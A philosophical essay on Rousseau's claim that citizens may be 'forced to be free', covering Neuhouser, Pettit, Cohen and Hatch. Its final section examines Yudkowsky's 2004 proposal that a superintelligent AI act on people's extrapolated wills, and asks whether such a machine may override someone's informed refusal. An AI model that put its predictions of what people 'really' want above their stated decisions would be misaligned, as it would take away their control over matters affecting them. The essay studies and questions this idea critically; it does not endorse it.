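Plamenatz treats the literal idea of forcing someone to be free as absurd and keeps only the lawful punishment. Affeldt tries to explain the forcing itself, an approach with some merit. Threats cannot make someone act of his own accord, but people may well become capable of governing themselves through pressures they did not choose. Parents who make a child keep a promise or wait her turn are enforcing a rule she has not yet adopted. They hope she will adopt it later, and without some such pressure she might never be able to.

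Rousseau faces the same problem for a whole people. In II.7 he says that for a new people to accept wise laws, the effect would have to become the cause, because men would already have to be what the laws are meant to make them. Patrick Riley, another interpreter of Rousseau, suggests that after a long civic education citizens might be free and no longer merely "forced to be free". Thévenon objects that the clause is about a subject's obedience to established laws, not about a temporary period at the start of a republic. This seems right about the clause, but it does not fully refute the developmental idea, since every child born in an old republic still has to become a citizen.

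The adult who refuses the tax is harder to explain in this way, because he has presumably gone through the change already. If he still lacks a general will, forcing him to pay is unlikely to give him one. The case for the developmental reading is therefore stronger if "forced" covers the steady pressure of living under common laws than if it means a single act of enforcement.

That wider meaning removes the protection the gambler had. He could tell his friends beforehand what they might do to him, and they could go wrong only by misremembering or exceeding what he said. Someone who does not yet have a general will cannot have asked anybody to hold him to it. He can only approve afterwards, and the people who trained him may have trained him to approve, as a strict religious sect can produce grateful members. His later thanks would be some evidence that the compulsion had done him good, but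 they could not show that it was his own will when it began.

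## Neuhouser's reading: law as protection from dependence on other people

Frederick Neuhouser, an American philosopher at Columbia University, finds in Rousseau an argument that compulsion can free a man by changing what other people can do to him. If it does, it matters less whether he asked for it or is grateful for it later. The argument starts from Rousseau's own reason for "forced to be free", which is that the compulsion protects people from personal dependence.

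In *Freedom, Dependence, and the General Will*, Neuhouser (1993) asks why Hegel credited Rousseau as the first to make the free will the basic principle of political philosophy. He reprinted the article as the second chapter of *Foundations of Hegel's Social Theory* (2000). He begins with the problem of I.6. Loveless (2019) explains in *Forced to be Free* that this problem arises because people who cooperate must adapt their actions to one another's interests.

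### How need turns into subjection

On this reading, a person is free when he is not subject to anyone else's will. Rousseau writes in *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764) that liberty consists less in doing what one wants than in not being subject to another person's will. This differs from independence, which means being able to do without other people. Rousseau needs the distinction because nobody who lives in society is independent, so if freedom required independence, no social contract could leave people free. *Autonomy and Happiness in Rousseau's Justification of the State* (2016) recommends Neuhouser's account of the distinction.

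The argument begins with how need makes people dependent on one another. In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau imagines early human beings who fed and sheltered themselves. If a stronger man drove one of them away from a tree, he could go to another. People lose this option once they specialise, because the division of labour leaves them unable to provide for themselves and so dependent on others, as an essay in the online forum Liberty Matters (2024) explains. Rousseau thinks the rich become dependent too, since they need other people's services. In a passage that Loveless quotes, he says man becomes in a sense the slave of his fellow men "even in becoming their master".

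Two people can need each other without either obeying the other. A baker needs flour and a miller needs customers, so if the miller becomes overbearing, the baker can threaten to stop buying. But suppose the miller could live for a year on his savings, while the baker would be ruined in a fortnight. The miller can then ask for more than the price of the flour. He can tell the baker whom to employ, or expect him to laugh at his jokes. He doesn't have to use force or even mention the flour, because the baker would be ruined long before the miller needed his business.

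Law can help by restricting what the miller may demand, and by keeping the two men from becoming so unequal. Rousseau wants it to do both. In II.11 of *The Social Contract*, he says that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, and none so poor that he has to sell himself. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, points out that this standard is vague, because Rousseau makes it depend on how covetous the poor are as well as on how much the rich own.

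The law must have force behind it, because the miller would gain by ignoring it. It must also be general, because if a magistrate could protect the baker as a personal favour, the baker would have to please the magistrate instead. In II.12 Rousseau therefore wants each citizen to be independent of all the others and very dependent on the city, since only the state's force makes its members free.

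If all this is right, obedience to law is a condition of freedom even for someone who resents it, just as a dyke keeps a man's field dry whether or not he approves of dykes. The comparison is imperfect because the law, unlike a dyke, can use force against the man it protects, but it explains why the argument does not depend on his agreement.

### Laws as inflexible as those of nature

In Book II of *Emile*, which appeared in the same year as *The Social Contract*, Rousseau distinguishes dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on men, which comes from society. He argues that dependence on things does not harm freedom or produce vices, while dependence on men produces all the vices and corrupts both master and slave. The remedy, if there is one, is "to substitute law for man" and to give the general will more strength than any particular will. If human laws could be as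 inflexible as the laws of nature, he says, dependence on men would become dependence on things again.

A farmer whose field floods may lose more than a baker who depends on a patron, but the baker has to flatter his patron and constantly study his moods. The patron may be no better off, since he depends on the opinions of the people he governs. Rousseau repeats a joke by the Athenian leader Themistocles, who said his little son was the master of Greece because the boy governed his mother, she governed Themistocles, he governed the Athenians and they governed the Greeks.

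Rousseau gives the same advice about bringing up a child. The tutor should rarely refuse but never take back a refusal, so that the child treats it like a wall and does not learn that crying can change it. Similarly, an inflexible law would leave the baker and the miller with nobody to beg or bribe.

But Rousseau says only what would follow *if* laws were like that. No one has to enforce a river, but laws need judges and constables, who can be lazy or favor their friends. Rousseau never became confident that anyone could solve this problem. In a 1767 letter to the Marquis de Mirabeau, he compared putting law above men to squaring the circle.

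A more troubling difficulty is that the tutor in *Emile* arranges many of the obstacles that the boy takes for necessity. Later in Book II, Rousseau advises the tutor to let the boy believe he is always the master, though the tutor really is, and remarks that no subjection is so perfect as one that looks like freedom. A rigid rule can therefore still serve the will of whoever made it. Rigid laws protect people from a lawmaker's whims, but not from a lawmaker who has calmly decided to exploit them.

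### A tenant who would rather do without the law

Suppose a weaver rents a cottage in a village where one man owns all the houses. The landlord can evict him with a week's notice, and the nearest empty cottage is a day's walk from his customers. The landlord is good-natured and has never evicted anybody. Still, when he asks for help with the hay, the weaver helps without pay, and when he speaks against the road tax in the assembly, the weaver votes with him.

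The assembly then passes a tenancy law. A landlord may now evict only for unpaid rent or damage, and must give six months' notice and prove his case in court. Tenants must pay on time and give the same notice before they leave. The constables enforce the law against both landlords and tenants, so the weaver loses the freedom to leave at the end of the week. He still needs the cottage, but the landlord can't use that need to get anything beyond the rent. The weaver can now vote as he likes and refuse to bring in the landlord's hay.

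Now suppose the landlord offers a tenth off the rent to any tenant who gives up the right to notice. The weaver trusts him and would gladly sign, but the law makes any such agreement invalid. The assembly had good reason for this rule, because if tenants could sign the right away, the landlord could soon refuse to rent a cottage to anyone who wouldn't, and the weaver would depend on him again. If the weaver signs anyway, the court ignores his signature and so keeps him out of the landlord's power against his own stated wish. This is probably the closest ordinary law comes to forcing someone to be free.

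The landlord must obey the law too, and it is harder to say what freedom he gets in return. He may need similar protection if he sells all his wool to one merchant or owes money to one bank. Rousseau would add that the landlord was never free while he had the weaver in his power, since Rousseau says in the *Letters Written from the Mountain* that nobody who is a master can be free. This may be true of a landlord who craves deference, but it is less convincing about one who just collects his rents. The better reason for compelling the landlord is to protect the weaver from him, and Berlin could accept that reason without calling the landlord free.

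The example also depends heavily on what the law requires. A law that enforced every lease exactly as written would be just as general, but the weaver would still have been subject to a week's notice. So a law does not protect people from dependence merely by being general and enforced. Rousseau recognizes this in a note to I.9, where he says that under bad governments equality before the law is an illusion that keeps the poor man poor and the rich man in possession of what he has usurped.

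Even a good tenancy law leaves some dependence in place, since the weaver may still want the landlord to nod to him in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this psychological dependence as the more important side of Rousseau's concern. Loveless complains that Neuhouser reduces freedom to the ability to act on one's own will, and thinks Rousseau also wanted to free people from the opinions of others. The complaint is rather unfair to Neuhouser, who makes dependence central to his account. Loveless may still be right about Rousseau's aim, but he seems optimistic in suggesting that equal political authority would free citizens from judging themselves against their neighbours. He notes himself that Rousseau traces this habit back to people admiring whoever sang or danced best, and equal political authority would not remove such differences in talent.

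### Whether the refuser is free in what he is forced to do

According to Neuhouser, the general will secures the citizen's freedom in two ways. It is a "precondition" of his freedom because it maintains the conditions under which other people can't subject him to their wills, and Neuhouser calls this freedom "objective". It is also an "embodiment" of his freedom because it is his own will, so he obeys himself when he obeys it. Neuhouser calls this freedom "subjective". The tenancy law makes the weaver objectively free whatever he thinks of it, but he would be subjectively free only if he recognised it as a law that he himself wills.

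The clause in I.7 requires the general will, since the refuser does not treat the law as his own will while he is refusing. He may still have a general will, as Rousseau believes, but the law protects him even if he does not. The constables can therefore be more honest than the official in Berlin's example. They can tell the man that they are overriding his objection and that the law they enforce keeps him out of his neighbours' power.

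They could not tell him that he has all the freedom a citizen should have. *Foundations of Hegel's Social Theory* also requires that people be able to affirm the institutions that make them free, and to see the principles of those institutions as coming from their own wills. On this account, a republic would fail in an important way if everyone in it were objectively free but paid taxes only because constables forced them to.

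An obvious objection is that even if the argument shows that compulsion keeps the refuser free in general, Rousseau seems to say more than this. A man can be free in general and still be unfree while two constables are taking his money. The weaver is safer from his landlord, but he wanted the lower rent and the court would not let him have it. Calling the payment or the refused bargain free would confuse the benefit of a rule with the act of obeying it.

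Neuhouser doesn't accept this division. Both of his accounts are meant to explain how citizens are subject only to their own wills, and are therefore free "in their obedience to the general will". On the objective account, the reasoning seems to be that every person has a fundamental interest in not being at somebody else's mercy. Rousseau treats this interest as part of being human, as his argument against voluntary slavery shows. A law that protects it therefore carries out something the man cannot sensibly disown, even if he does not recognise the law as his. In *Foundations*, Neuhouser adds that a concern for "the fundamental interests of individuals as such" is enough to settle what a rational state is for.

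This reading assumes much less about the refuser than Berlin's "real" self did. It assumes only that he doesn't want to be in another man's power, which is true of nearly everyone, and not that deep down he loves the road or would be public-spirited if he thought harder. But he can have that wish without willing to pay this particular tax. If he alone kept his money, the law would still protect him perfectly well. An exemption for him would mainly hurt his neighbours, who would have to rely on his goodwill for what the law takes from everybody else. That is a reason to make him pay, but it concerns their freedom more than his own.

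Whether a given law protects anyone from dependence is also a question of fact. The tenancy law plainly does, but a road tax does so only indirectly, and a foolish one might not at all. The citizen who refuses because he believes the road will ruin the republic could be right. Neuhouser's argument works better for the legal order as a whole than for each law in it.

Even while he pays, the refuser is still free in one sense. The constables can't ask him for more than the tax, and he can't get out of it by doing them favors. He is obeying a rule, and if the rule is what Rousseau wants it to be, no particular person has power over him. He is free in the same way as the farmer beside the river, who has no master but has much less than he had before. Berlin would say that the refuser's freedom has shrunk, and both descriptions can be true. This reading makes Rousseau's sentence defensible, but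 it also makes freedom compatible with being unable to do what one wants.

### Whether the assembly becomes the master

The argument so far doesn't require the weaver to have voted. A kind king could have issued the same tenancy law. Hatch thinks this is a general weakness of accounts that define the general will by the common good, and reports that Neuhouser, like some other interpreters, distances himself from Rousseau's insistence that citizens vote on laws in person. In Hatch's example, a couple share an idea of what is good for them both. If one replaces the television without telling the other, they have not replaced it together, even if the other later approves. In the same way, a law could serve the weaver's interests without being an act of his will. Rousseau says in III.15 that a law the people have not ratified in person is no law at all, and that the English are free only while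 electing their parliament.

Yet the weaver has a reason to want a vote even if he cares only about protection. A king who could grant the tenancy law could also repeal it when the tenants annoyed him, so they would have to please him, much as they once had to please the landlord.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom, which he calls republican, around this worry. In his view, a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in his choices at will, even if they never use it. Under Berlin's negative conception of liberty, the weaver was free before the tenancy law so long as his good-natured landlord left him alone. Pettit would say he was unfree, because the landlord could have changed his mind. Pettit's idea of freedom is close to what Neuhouser calls objective freedom.

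In "Rousseau's Dilemma" (2016), Pettit accepts that Rousseau's republic would protect citizens from one another, but he has doubts about the state that would do so. In another chapter, he treats state power as a problem that republican ideas themselves raise, and he criticises the general will as an answer to it. Any king, assembly or machine strong enough to restrain every landlord is also strong enough to take the landlords' place.

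Rousseau answers that the sovereign is everyone, but he also makes this sovereign absolute. Pettit objects that citizens then have a say in a law before the assembly votes on it but can't contest it as individuals afterwards. Rousseau intended this, since the contract in I.6 leaves individuals no rights against the public.

Suppose sixty of the households in the republic own land and forty rent it, and the sixty vote to repeal the tenancy law. The repeal is general and names nobody, and the weaver had a vote. He is now at the mercy of his landlord again, and also of the sixty, who can restore his protection or withhold it. Rousseau could reply that the majority no longer expresses the general will and that liberty is therefore lost. But he gives nobody the authority to establish this, and the sixty are unlikely to do it themselves.

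Rousseau provides some safeguards. He wants to limit inequality, which would make a sixty-forty split less likely, and he warns against factions in II.3. In III.18 he has the people meet at fixed times to vote on whether to keep their form of government and its current officials. In IV.5 he describes a tribunate, a body whose only power is to block what others do. This comes closest to what Pettit wants, but Rousseau's tribunes guard the laws and the balance between the government and the people. He doesn't say that the weaver could complain to them about a law.

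Pettit prefers an older republican arrangement, in which several bodies share power and check one another, and citizens can challenge what the state does to them. The weaver might then ask a court to stop the repeal. Rousseau would ask who protects the weaver from the court, and the landlord could have asked the same judges a year earlier to stop the tenancy law. These are real drawbacks, but Pettit's arrangement still seems better than Rousseau's for someone who keeps losing votes. If the sixty can do what they like with the weaver, the republic has not freed him from personal dependence, and its constables can no longer give that as their reason for forcing him to obey.

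## Cohen's reading: being held to reasons one shares

The sixty households win the vote to repeal the tenancy law, but they would struggle to justify the repeal to the weaver. They want tenants who will bring in the hay for nothing, and no tenant could accept that as a reason. Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, thinks that Rousseau's idea of freedom depends on whether citizens can give one another reasons they all accept. If they can, a person who obeys the law is following his own judgment about what they should do together.

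In *Reflections on Rousseau*, Cohen (1986) takes the basic problem of political philosophy to be describing a social order that encourages its members' autonomy, or ability to govern themselves. He argues that egalitarian democratic institutions best fit both this aim and the fact that institutions do much to shape what people want and how they see themselves. His later book, *Rousseau: A Free Community of Equals* (2010), develops this approach and reconstructs what he calls the "society of the general will".

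### The society of the general will

Cohen sets four conditions for such a society. Its members have separate interests, so wishing to keep their money doesn't make them worse citizens. They share an understanding of the common good, and know that they share it. When the common good conflicts with their private interests, they give priority to reasons based on the common good. Finally, they can be reasonably confident that their institutions serve the common good as they understand it. Hatch notes that Cohen also requires this confidence to be broadly correct, which rules out a society whose members are content but deceived about their institutions.

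For Cohen, the common good gives equal weight to the good of each citizen. This limits the reasons people can give for or against a proposal. In the assembly that votes on the road tax, a mill owner may argue for a bridge because half the village cannot reach the market in winter. He may cite the benefit to his own journey only if he thinks everyone's journey matters equally and his is unusually bad. Citizens who accept this limit can still disagree about whether to build the bridge.

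According to Hatch, Cohen takes the general will to be each citizen's ability to act for reasons based on the shared understanding of the common good. This differs from the "real" self in Berlin's argument because the citizen already uses these reasons, for example when he complains that his neighbour has dumped rubbish in the stream. No ruler has to work out what he would think if he were wiser.

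Cohen criticises Rousseau's exclusion of women from citizenship and is uneasy about his attraction to close-knit, uniform communities. He also thinks some of Rousseau's remarks exaggerate how united the citizens of a modern state would have to be.

### How obeying the law can be obeying oneself

Suppose a widow in the republic is deciding in July how to vote on the road tax. She would like to keep her ten coins, but she believes it matters more that every household be able to reach the market, so she votes for the tax. When the collector comes in October, she has seen a coat she wants, but she pays. The law requires her to do what she judged everyone should do, for the reasons that persuaded her. If the assembly had passed the tax to benefit the mayor's brother, who sells gravel, she would have been paying to serve someone else's purposes, even if the road turned out well.

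Cohen's account therefore requires more of the citizen than Neuhouser's argument about protection from dependence. A tenancy law can protect a weaver who sees no point in it, but the widow is autonomous only because she accepts the reasons for the tax and puts them first. Cohen's account also avoids a weakness in the comparison with the gambler who gave away his bank card, because the widow can govern herself calmly, without a craving to struggle against.

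But someone can accept a reason for doing something and still deny that others may force him to do it. Most people who agree that they should exercise more would object to being forced to. So Cohen's account of why the widow is free when she pays does not yet explain why anyone may force the man who refuses.

### Assurance and the free rider

None of the four conditions mentions force, but they suggest its purpose. Say the road costs a thousand coins a year and a hundred households owe ten each. If thirty find that they can safely keep their money, the other seventy must pay more than fourteen each or let the road decay. Some of the seventy will then stop paying too, though they are no greedier than before, because they don't want to be the only ones making sacrifices. They can no longer be confident that the tax treats everyone's good equally.

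Rousseau knew of this problem and addressed it in a chapter of the Geneva Manuscript, an early draft of *The Social Contract* from about 1756, which Dahlsten discusses in *Creating Citizens*. He was answering the philosopher Denis Diderot, who had imagined a man who reasons only from his own interest, and he lets this man argue back. The man says he prefers his own happiness to everyone else's. He grants that a just law might benefit him, but says he would need to be sure that others would observe it towards him as scrupulously as he observed it towards them. Rousseau cut the chapter, but Dahlsten finds the same logic in the person in I.7 who refuses to obey the general will.

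Enforcement provides the assurance that people demand. Once everyone knows that the collector will visit every house, the widow can pay without worrying that others are taking advantage of her. On this account, force mainly protects people who are willing to do their part from those who take the benefits and leave the duties to others. This fits Rousseau's remark that the undertaking to compel refusers gives force to all the other undertakings.

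It is less clear that this makes the free rider himself free. The constables hold him to a judgment he already makes about everyone else, so by his own standards he owes the ten coins. But he pays out of fear of the penalty, whereas the widow acted on her judgment. Force can make him do what the reasons he accepts require, but it cannot make him act for those reasons.

Cohen's account therefore supports a more modest claim than Rousseau's sentence seems to make. The free rider pays under a law he could justify to himself, and enforcing it helps maintain a society in which he can be autonomous whenever he chooses to put the common good first. Even this claim assumes that he gives the common good some weight. The man in the Geneva Manuscript says he already knows what justice is and wants to know what interest he has in being just. If he means this, the constables may be fully entitled to collect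 from him for his neighbours' sake, but they are not carrying out any judgment of his.

### The citizen who dissents in good faith

A retired soldier also refuses to pay. He would gladly give twenty coins for a road he believed in, but he has studied the frontier and thinks this one will let a hostile neighbour bring its guns into the town in a day. He argued this in the assembly and was outvoted.

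The soldier seems to satisfy all of Cohen's conditions. Like the others, he wants a safe and prosperous republic. He puts it ahead of his own convenience, and until now he has trusted the assembly. The constables could tell the free rider that his own judgment as a citizen condemned him, but they cannot tell the soldier this, because they are overriding his judgment as a citizen. His public spirit makes the case harder, since Cohen takes freedom to consist in acting on just the sort of reasons that lead the soldier to refuse.

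One could reply that the soldier should reconsider, because the majority is more likely to be right than he is. Philosophers since Brian Barry in 1965 have supported this idea with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The theorem seems to fit Rousseau's view well, since he treats votes as opinions about what the general will is.

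Hatch refers readers to Cohen for the limits of this argument, and the theorem's assumptions suggest some. If each voter has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. If most of the voters formed their opinion from one persuasive pamphlet, their votes provide little more evidence than the pamphlet does. The soldier may also know more about artillery than the other hundred put together, in which case their average reliability on other questions is weak evidence of their reliability on this one.

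Even if the majority is likely to be right, deferring to it is hard to reconcile with autonomy. Todorovic (2011), in *Plausibility of the "General Will"*, considers an objection by the philosopher David Estlund the most compelling one against Rousseau on this point. Estlund criticises theories on which a law binds people because it is correct, since they expect someone who has lost a vote to give up his own view on the majority's word. The soldier might do this sensibly, as a patient trusts a doctor, but he would be obeying himself only in the weak sense that the patient does.

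Cohen can give a better answer by separating whether the road is a good idea from whether to obey an assembly that has honestly decided to build it. People who share an understanding of the common good will often disagree about how to achieve it, and if each acted on his own conclusion they could achieve very little. The soldier may conclude that the republic is better off if he pays and campaigns for repeal than if citizens pay only for projects they voted for. He then acts on his own judgment when he pays, though he still thinks the tax is a mistake. Cohen's requirement that institutions *generally* serve the common good leaves room for this, since one bad road does not show that they have stopped doing so.

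This answer also lets the constables be honest with the soldier. They can tell him that he made an argument in terms his fellow citizens accept, that they rejected it, and that he can make it again next year. They do not have to tell him that he secretly agrees or that his protest shows how confused he is.

But it only works while the soldier expects less harm from the road than from people ignoring the assembly. He thinks the road may bring an invasion, after which there would be no assembly to obey. If he has weighed both harms and still concludes that he must refuse, the constables are not enforcing any judgment of his. Cohen could say that the assembly may compel him anyway, because somebody has to decide and his neighbours are entitled to refuse to leave the decision to him. That seems right, but it justifies the compulsion without making the soldier free.

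Someone may also reject the shared understanding itself. A hermit who thinks that markets corrupt the soul has no use for a better way to reach one. Cohen's conditions are then not met, so his argument cannot show that the hermit obeys himself. This makes the argument hard to apply to any large society whose members disagree about how to live.

### Whether autonomy is enough

Other scholars also make autonomy central to Rousseau. Scott traces this school's name, "social autonomy", to Cohen's 1986 article, and its origins to Ernst Cassirer's Kantian interpretation of 1932. Rafeeq Hasan is the school's most persistent critic. In *Frihed og lykke i Rousseaus retfærdiggørelse af staten* (Freedom and happiness in Rousseau's justification of the state), Hasan (2014) counts John Rawls, Nicholas Dent and Neuhouser among its members as well as Cohen, and objects that they all leave happiness out of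 the justification of the state.

Rousseau often talks about happiness, and in one fragment that Hasan quotes, he says that coercion is only a means to the happiness of the people. Cohen accounts for such remarks by distinguishing legitimacy from stability. Citizens who find part of their happiness in the common happiness will obey just laws more willingly, so the society will last longer, but the laws' legitimacy does not depend on this.

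Hasan replies that this reading cannot make sense of the legislator in II.7, who must feel capable of changing human nature. If the contract only protected each person's basic interests, sensible people could accept it without any change in their nature. Defenders of social autonomy can answer that even people who benefit from good laws find it hard to obey them year after year. Hasan thinks the passage goes further. He takes the contract to have two aims, first to keep people from subjecting one another and then to make possible a common life in which each finds his happiness in that of the whole.

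Kant objected that if the state exists to make people happy, their rights seem to last only as long as the ruler thinks those rights promote happiness. Hasan answers that respect for rights is part of this happiness, much as putting is part of playing golf well rather than a means to it. A people whose ruler violated their rights for their own good would therefore not be happy in this sense.

Hasan's most useful example is a rich man who votes for higher taxes on the rich because everyone subject to the law could rationally consent to it. This is roughly how Cohen's citizen reasons. Hasan then imagines the man helping to run the local school, even though his own child goes to a private one. The man helps because he has come to see the other children's interests as his own. Hasan thinks Rousseau would want citizens to reason more like this.

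Hasan is probably right that Rousseau wanted something like this attractive picture, but it changes little about what the constables may enforce. In a note to *Autonomy and Happiness in Rousseau's Justification of the State*, Hasan says that the obligation to find one's happiness in the common happiness most likely cannot be enforced. The republic can take the refuser's ten coins, but it may not force him to help at the school or to enjoy it. Without this restriction, an official could compel a man for the sake of a happiness he did not yet want, and would be very close to the official Berlin feared.

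Rousseau himself is less careful. In IV.8 he gives the republic a civil religion, a short creed meant to make people sociable. He says the sovereign cannot oblige anyone to believe it but may banish those who do not. Hasan reads the refusal to compel belief as respect for individual rights. That reading is generous, since Rousseau also prescribes death for anyone who publicly accepts the creed and then behaves as if he did not believe it.

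In *Rousseau on the ground of obligation*, Hasan (2018) gives a different reason why autonomy is not enough. He argues that obligations bind people because they satisfy human psychology, above all *amour-propre*, the desire for others to recognise one's worth. This could help with the soldier, who may respect a decision he thinks foolish because his vote counted for as much as the mill owner's and the others listened to him. It would help much less with someone the assembly habitually ignores.

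Dahlsten accepts that reason justifies the contract in principle but doubts that it would persuade many people in practice. Rousseau promises to enlighten the self-interested man's reason, but also to "warm his heart with new feelings". In I.8, a man begins to consult his reason only once he lives in the civil state, so reason can hardly have brought him there. This objection is weaker against Cohen than Dahlsten suggests, since Cohen had said in 1986 that institutions shape people's motives. But it does mean that the republic partly produces the agreement that is supposed to make its laws the citizens' own. Their agreement is better evidence of autonomy if they can hear the case against it and sometimes change their minds.

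### Hatch and the will that citizens share

The vote matters little in Cohen's account. He says that direct participation in lawmaking "is about preserving sovereignty, about ensuring its stability", and does not treat it as part of what sovereignty is. Hatch finds this hard to reconcile with Rousseau's claim that a people stops being free the moment it gives itself representatives. If Rousseau had been worried only about stability, he could have said that deputies are unreliable, but in III.15 he says that a will cannot be represented at all. In II.1 Rousseau makes both points, and Hatch notes that he introduces the point about unreliability with "en effet" (indeed), as an addition to the main argument.

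Hatch's alternative starts from his view that a will is an ability to settle on a course of action in light of some idea of what is good. A voting procedure alone has no aim, so it is no more a will than a coin toss is, and a shared conception of the good does not decide anything by itself. The general will needs both the procedure and the conception, and Hatch argues that the citizens share a single capacity of this kind. Two people who can whistle each have their own ability, but the judges of a supreme court share one power to decide cases, and none of them can use it alone.

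To explain how a decision that belongs to everyone can also belong to a citizen who opposed it, Hatch compares lawmaking to two musicians playing a melody together. Each can say "I am playing this melody" if she can play a melody, uses that ability in the performance, and knows what they are doing together. If someone recorded a few of one musician's notes and built a tune around them, she would have supplied material for the tune without playing it.

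The citizen's own attitude matters too. One kind of voter makes up his mind about what the republic should do and uses his vote to get it. When he loses, he has only had what Hatch calls "shareholder's freedom", a tiny share of control over a decision he rejects. The citizen Rousseau hopes for offers his vote as an opinion and waits for the count to settle what he wills. He wants most of all for the citizens to decide together, so he is a co-author of the law even when he argued against it.

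This makes better sense of Rousseau's claim that the outvoted citizen would not have been free if his own opinion had prevailed. If the assembly had followed the soldier's advice against the majority, it would have stopped the road but also ended the practice of deciding together, which he values more than stopping the road. Similarly, many people have argued against a plan among family or friends, then gone along with it without feeling ordered about.

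It is much harder to feel this about an invasion. The soldier can hardly leave his will open until the votes are in if he thinks one result will destroy the town. Hatch does not ask him to accept a vote that ignores the common good, since such a vote does not express the shared will. But if the soldier is right, his neighbours have only misjudged the danger, not ignored the common good. Hatch also admits that Rousseau thought merging people's wills in this way was a task for a god. The freedom Hatch describes depends on the citizen seeing the decision as his own, so the constables cannot give it to a man who now sees it only as other people's. At most they can preserve the assembly in which he might one day see it differently.

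Hatch allows that people can will something without knowing it. If the Mediterranean diet is the best, someone who wants the best diet wants the Mediterranean diet in one sense, even if he has never heard of it. In the same sense, citizens who want the common good already want whatever laws would serve it, much as Fred wants the box with the diamond. John Noone, another interpreter of Rousseau whom Hatch mentions, calls what a person would decide with full information and no errors of reasoning his "real" will, and what he does decide his "actual" will. But for Hatch the general will does not knowingly will any particular law until the citizens have deliberated and voted, so even a machine's perfect prediction of their vote would not yet be a law they had made.

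## Yudkowsky's proposal and what it says about people who object

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed something close to a machine that predicts what people would decide and acts on the prediction. It would act where people's extrapolated wills agree and, at least at first, would not call an assembly. He reached this proposal by asking what the builders of a superintelligent AI should do if they do not want to become rulers themselves.

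### Why the builders should not simply decide

Yudkowsky thinks that giving such an AI a short list of good principles would go badly, even if the AI followed the list perfectly. He argues that people have hundreds of separate drives, so an AI that served only ten would sacrifice the others whenever they conflicted with those ten. He mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their liberty.

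The AI's builders may also be wrong about morality. Yudkowsky notes that people who were not very old in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He asks which ordinary practices of today, perhaps caging chimpanzees or sending children to school, will horrify later generations. An AI that fixed its makers' moral opinions in place would preserve such mistakes permanently. It also can't safely do whatever people tell it to. Fred loses only a diamond when he asks for the wrong box and gets it, but someone who made an equally mistaken request to a superintelligence could kill a great many people.

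To find a better aim, Yudkowsky imagines that programmers from al-Qaeda are about to build the first superintelligence and sincerely want advice. They would ignore an American atheist who told them to program in his values, just as he would ignore advice to program in the Qur'an. But they might accept that they could be wrong without knowing it, and that the AI should therefore work from what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Each side would also ask the other to include everybody, because it couldn't persuade the other to include only its own friends. Yudkowsky tries to follow this advice himself. Arbital compares the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but can agree on how to find out.

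This is a good argument against builders who want to impose their own opinions, and a critic who prefers some other standard has to explain why everyone else should live under it. But Fred could accept the whole argument and still ask why the AI doesn't consult him. Even if the programmers shouldn't substitute their will for his, the argument hasn't yet shown that the AI should act on a prediction of his will instead of his answer.

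### How the AI would extrapolate a will

Yudkowsky calls a procedure for working out what people want a "dynamic". The programmers write only the initial dynamic, which is mainly meant to find out what people would want to replace it with. In principle, it approximates the opinion a person would give after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for another fifty. The AI would do this with a model of the person's mind. It would also model how people influence one another, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to the person he would normally become.

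The AI must also model Fred as more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people, but the AI can see that he made this up and that his real motive is hatred. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI works out that if he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's extrapolated will. The question here is only whether helping with the murder would help Fred, though most people would want to stop him for Steve's sake anyway. Yudkowsky's answer is convincing because the plan violates a principle that Fred already holds. Fred is like the gambler who gave his bank card to his friends, except that he has not asked anyone to stop him.

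Since such predictions can fail, Yudkowsky introduces rough measures of how far to trust them. "Spread" is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his extrapolated will about bananas has spread. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he had one but would complain indignantly if he did not. "Distance" is measured from Fred's actual decision, or "ground zero", and is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated will to him as he is now. The distance is short if he would readily agree after an explanation, as he would about the diamond. It is medium if he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious in hindsight, as Yudkowsky thinks he would about Steve. It is long if he would not understand the answer at all.

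Stubbornness can also count as muddle. Yudkowsky would call Fred's will muddled if Fred refused to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and was still indignant on finding box A empty. That description seems fair, but it means the AI would give Fred's opposition less weight when it combines people's wills.

If the spread and muddle become too great, the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down. It must not force people's wills to agree either, and Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may want nothing coherent. He is fairly hopeful, though, because some quarrels rest on factual mistakes that better knowledge would remove. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, because the two sides of a conflict hate each other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone,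 add up.

### When Fred has heard the argument

In section 2.2 of the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky warns about how people might use this way of thinking. He says a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's will beyond what the friend would readily agree to. Fred's informed refusal therefore "settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's will while Fred protests. People can usually act for one another only on short-distance extrapolations. He recognises exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

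This rule is about as clear as Berlin could have wanted, but Yudkowsky then describes a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred tells it to stop its insolent backtalk and follow orders, so it grants the wish. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever gave Fred this genie has not helped him, and he sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet. He ends by saying that "different precautions apply" to genies and humans because genies are not human.

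The example is too weak to support much of a difference. It shows that a powerful machine should sometimes refuse an order, but not that the machine may do something to Fred that he has refused. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a customer poison does not gain the right to force medicine on him. Fred also told the genie to stop explaining, so the example does not cover someone who listens carefully to the argument and still says no.

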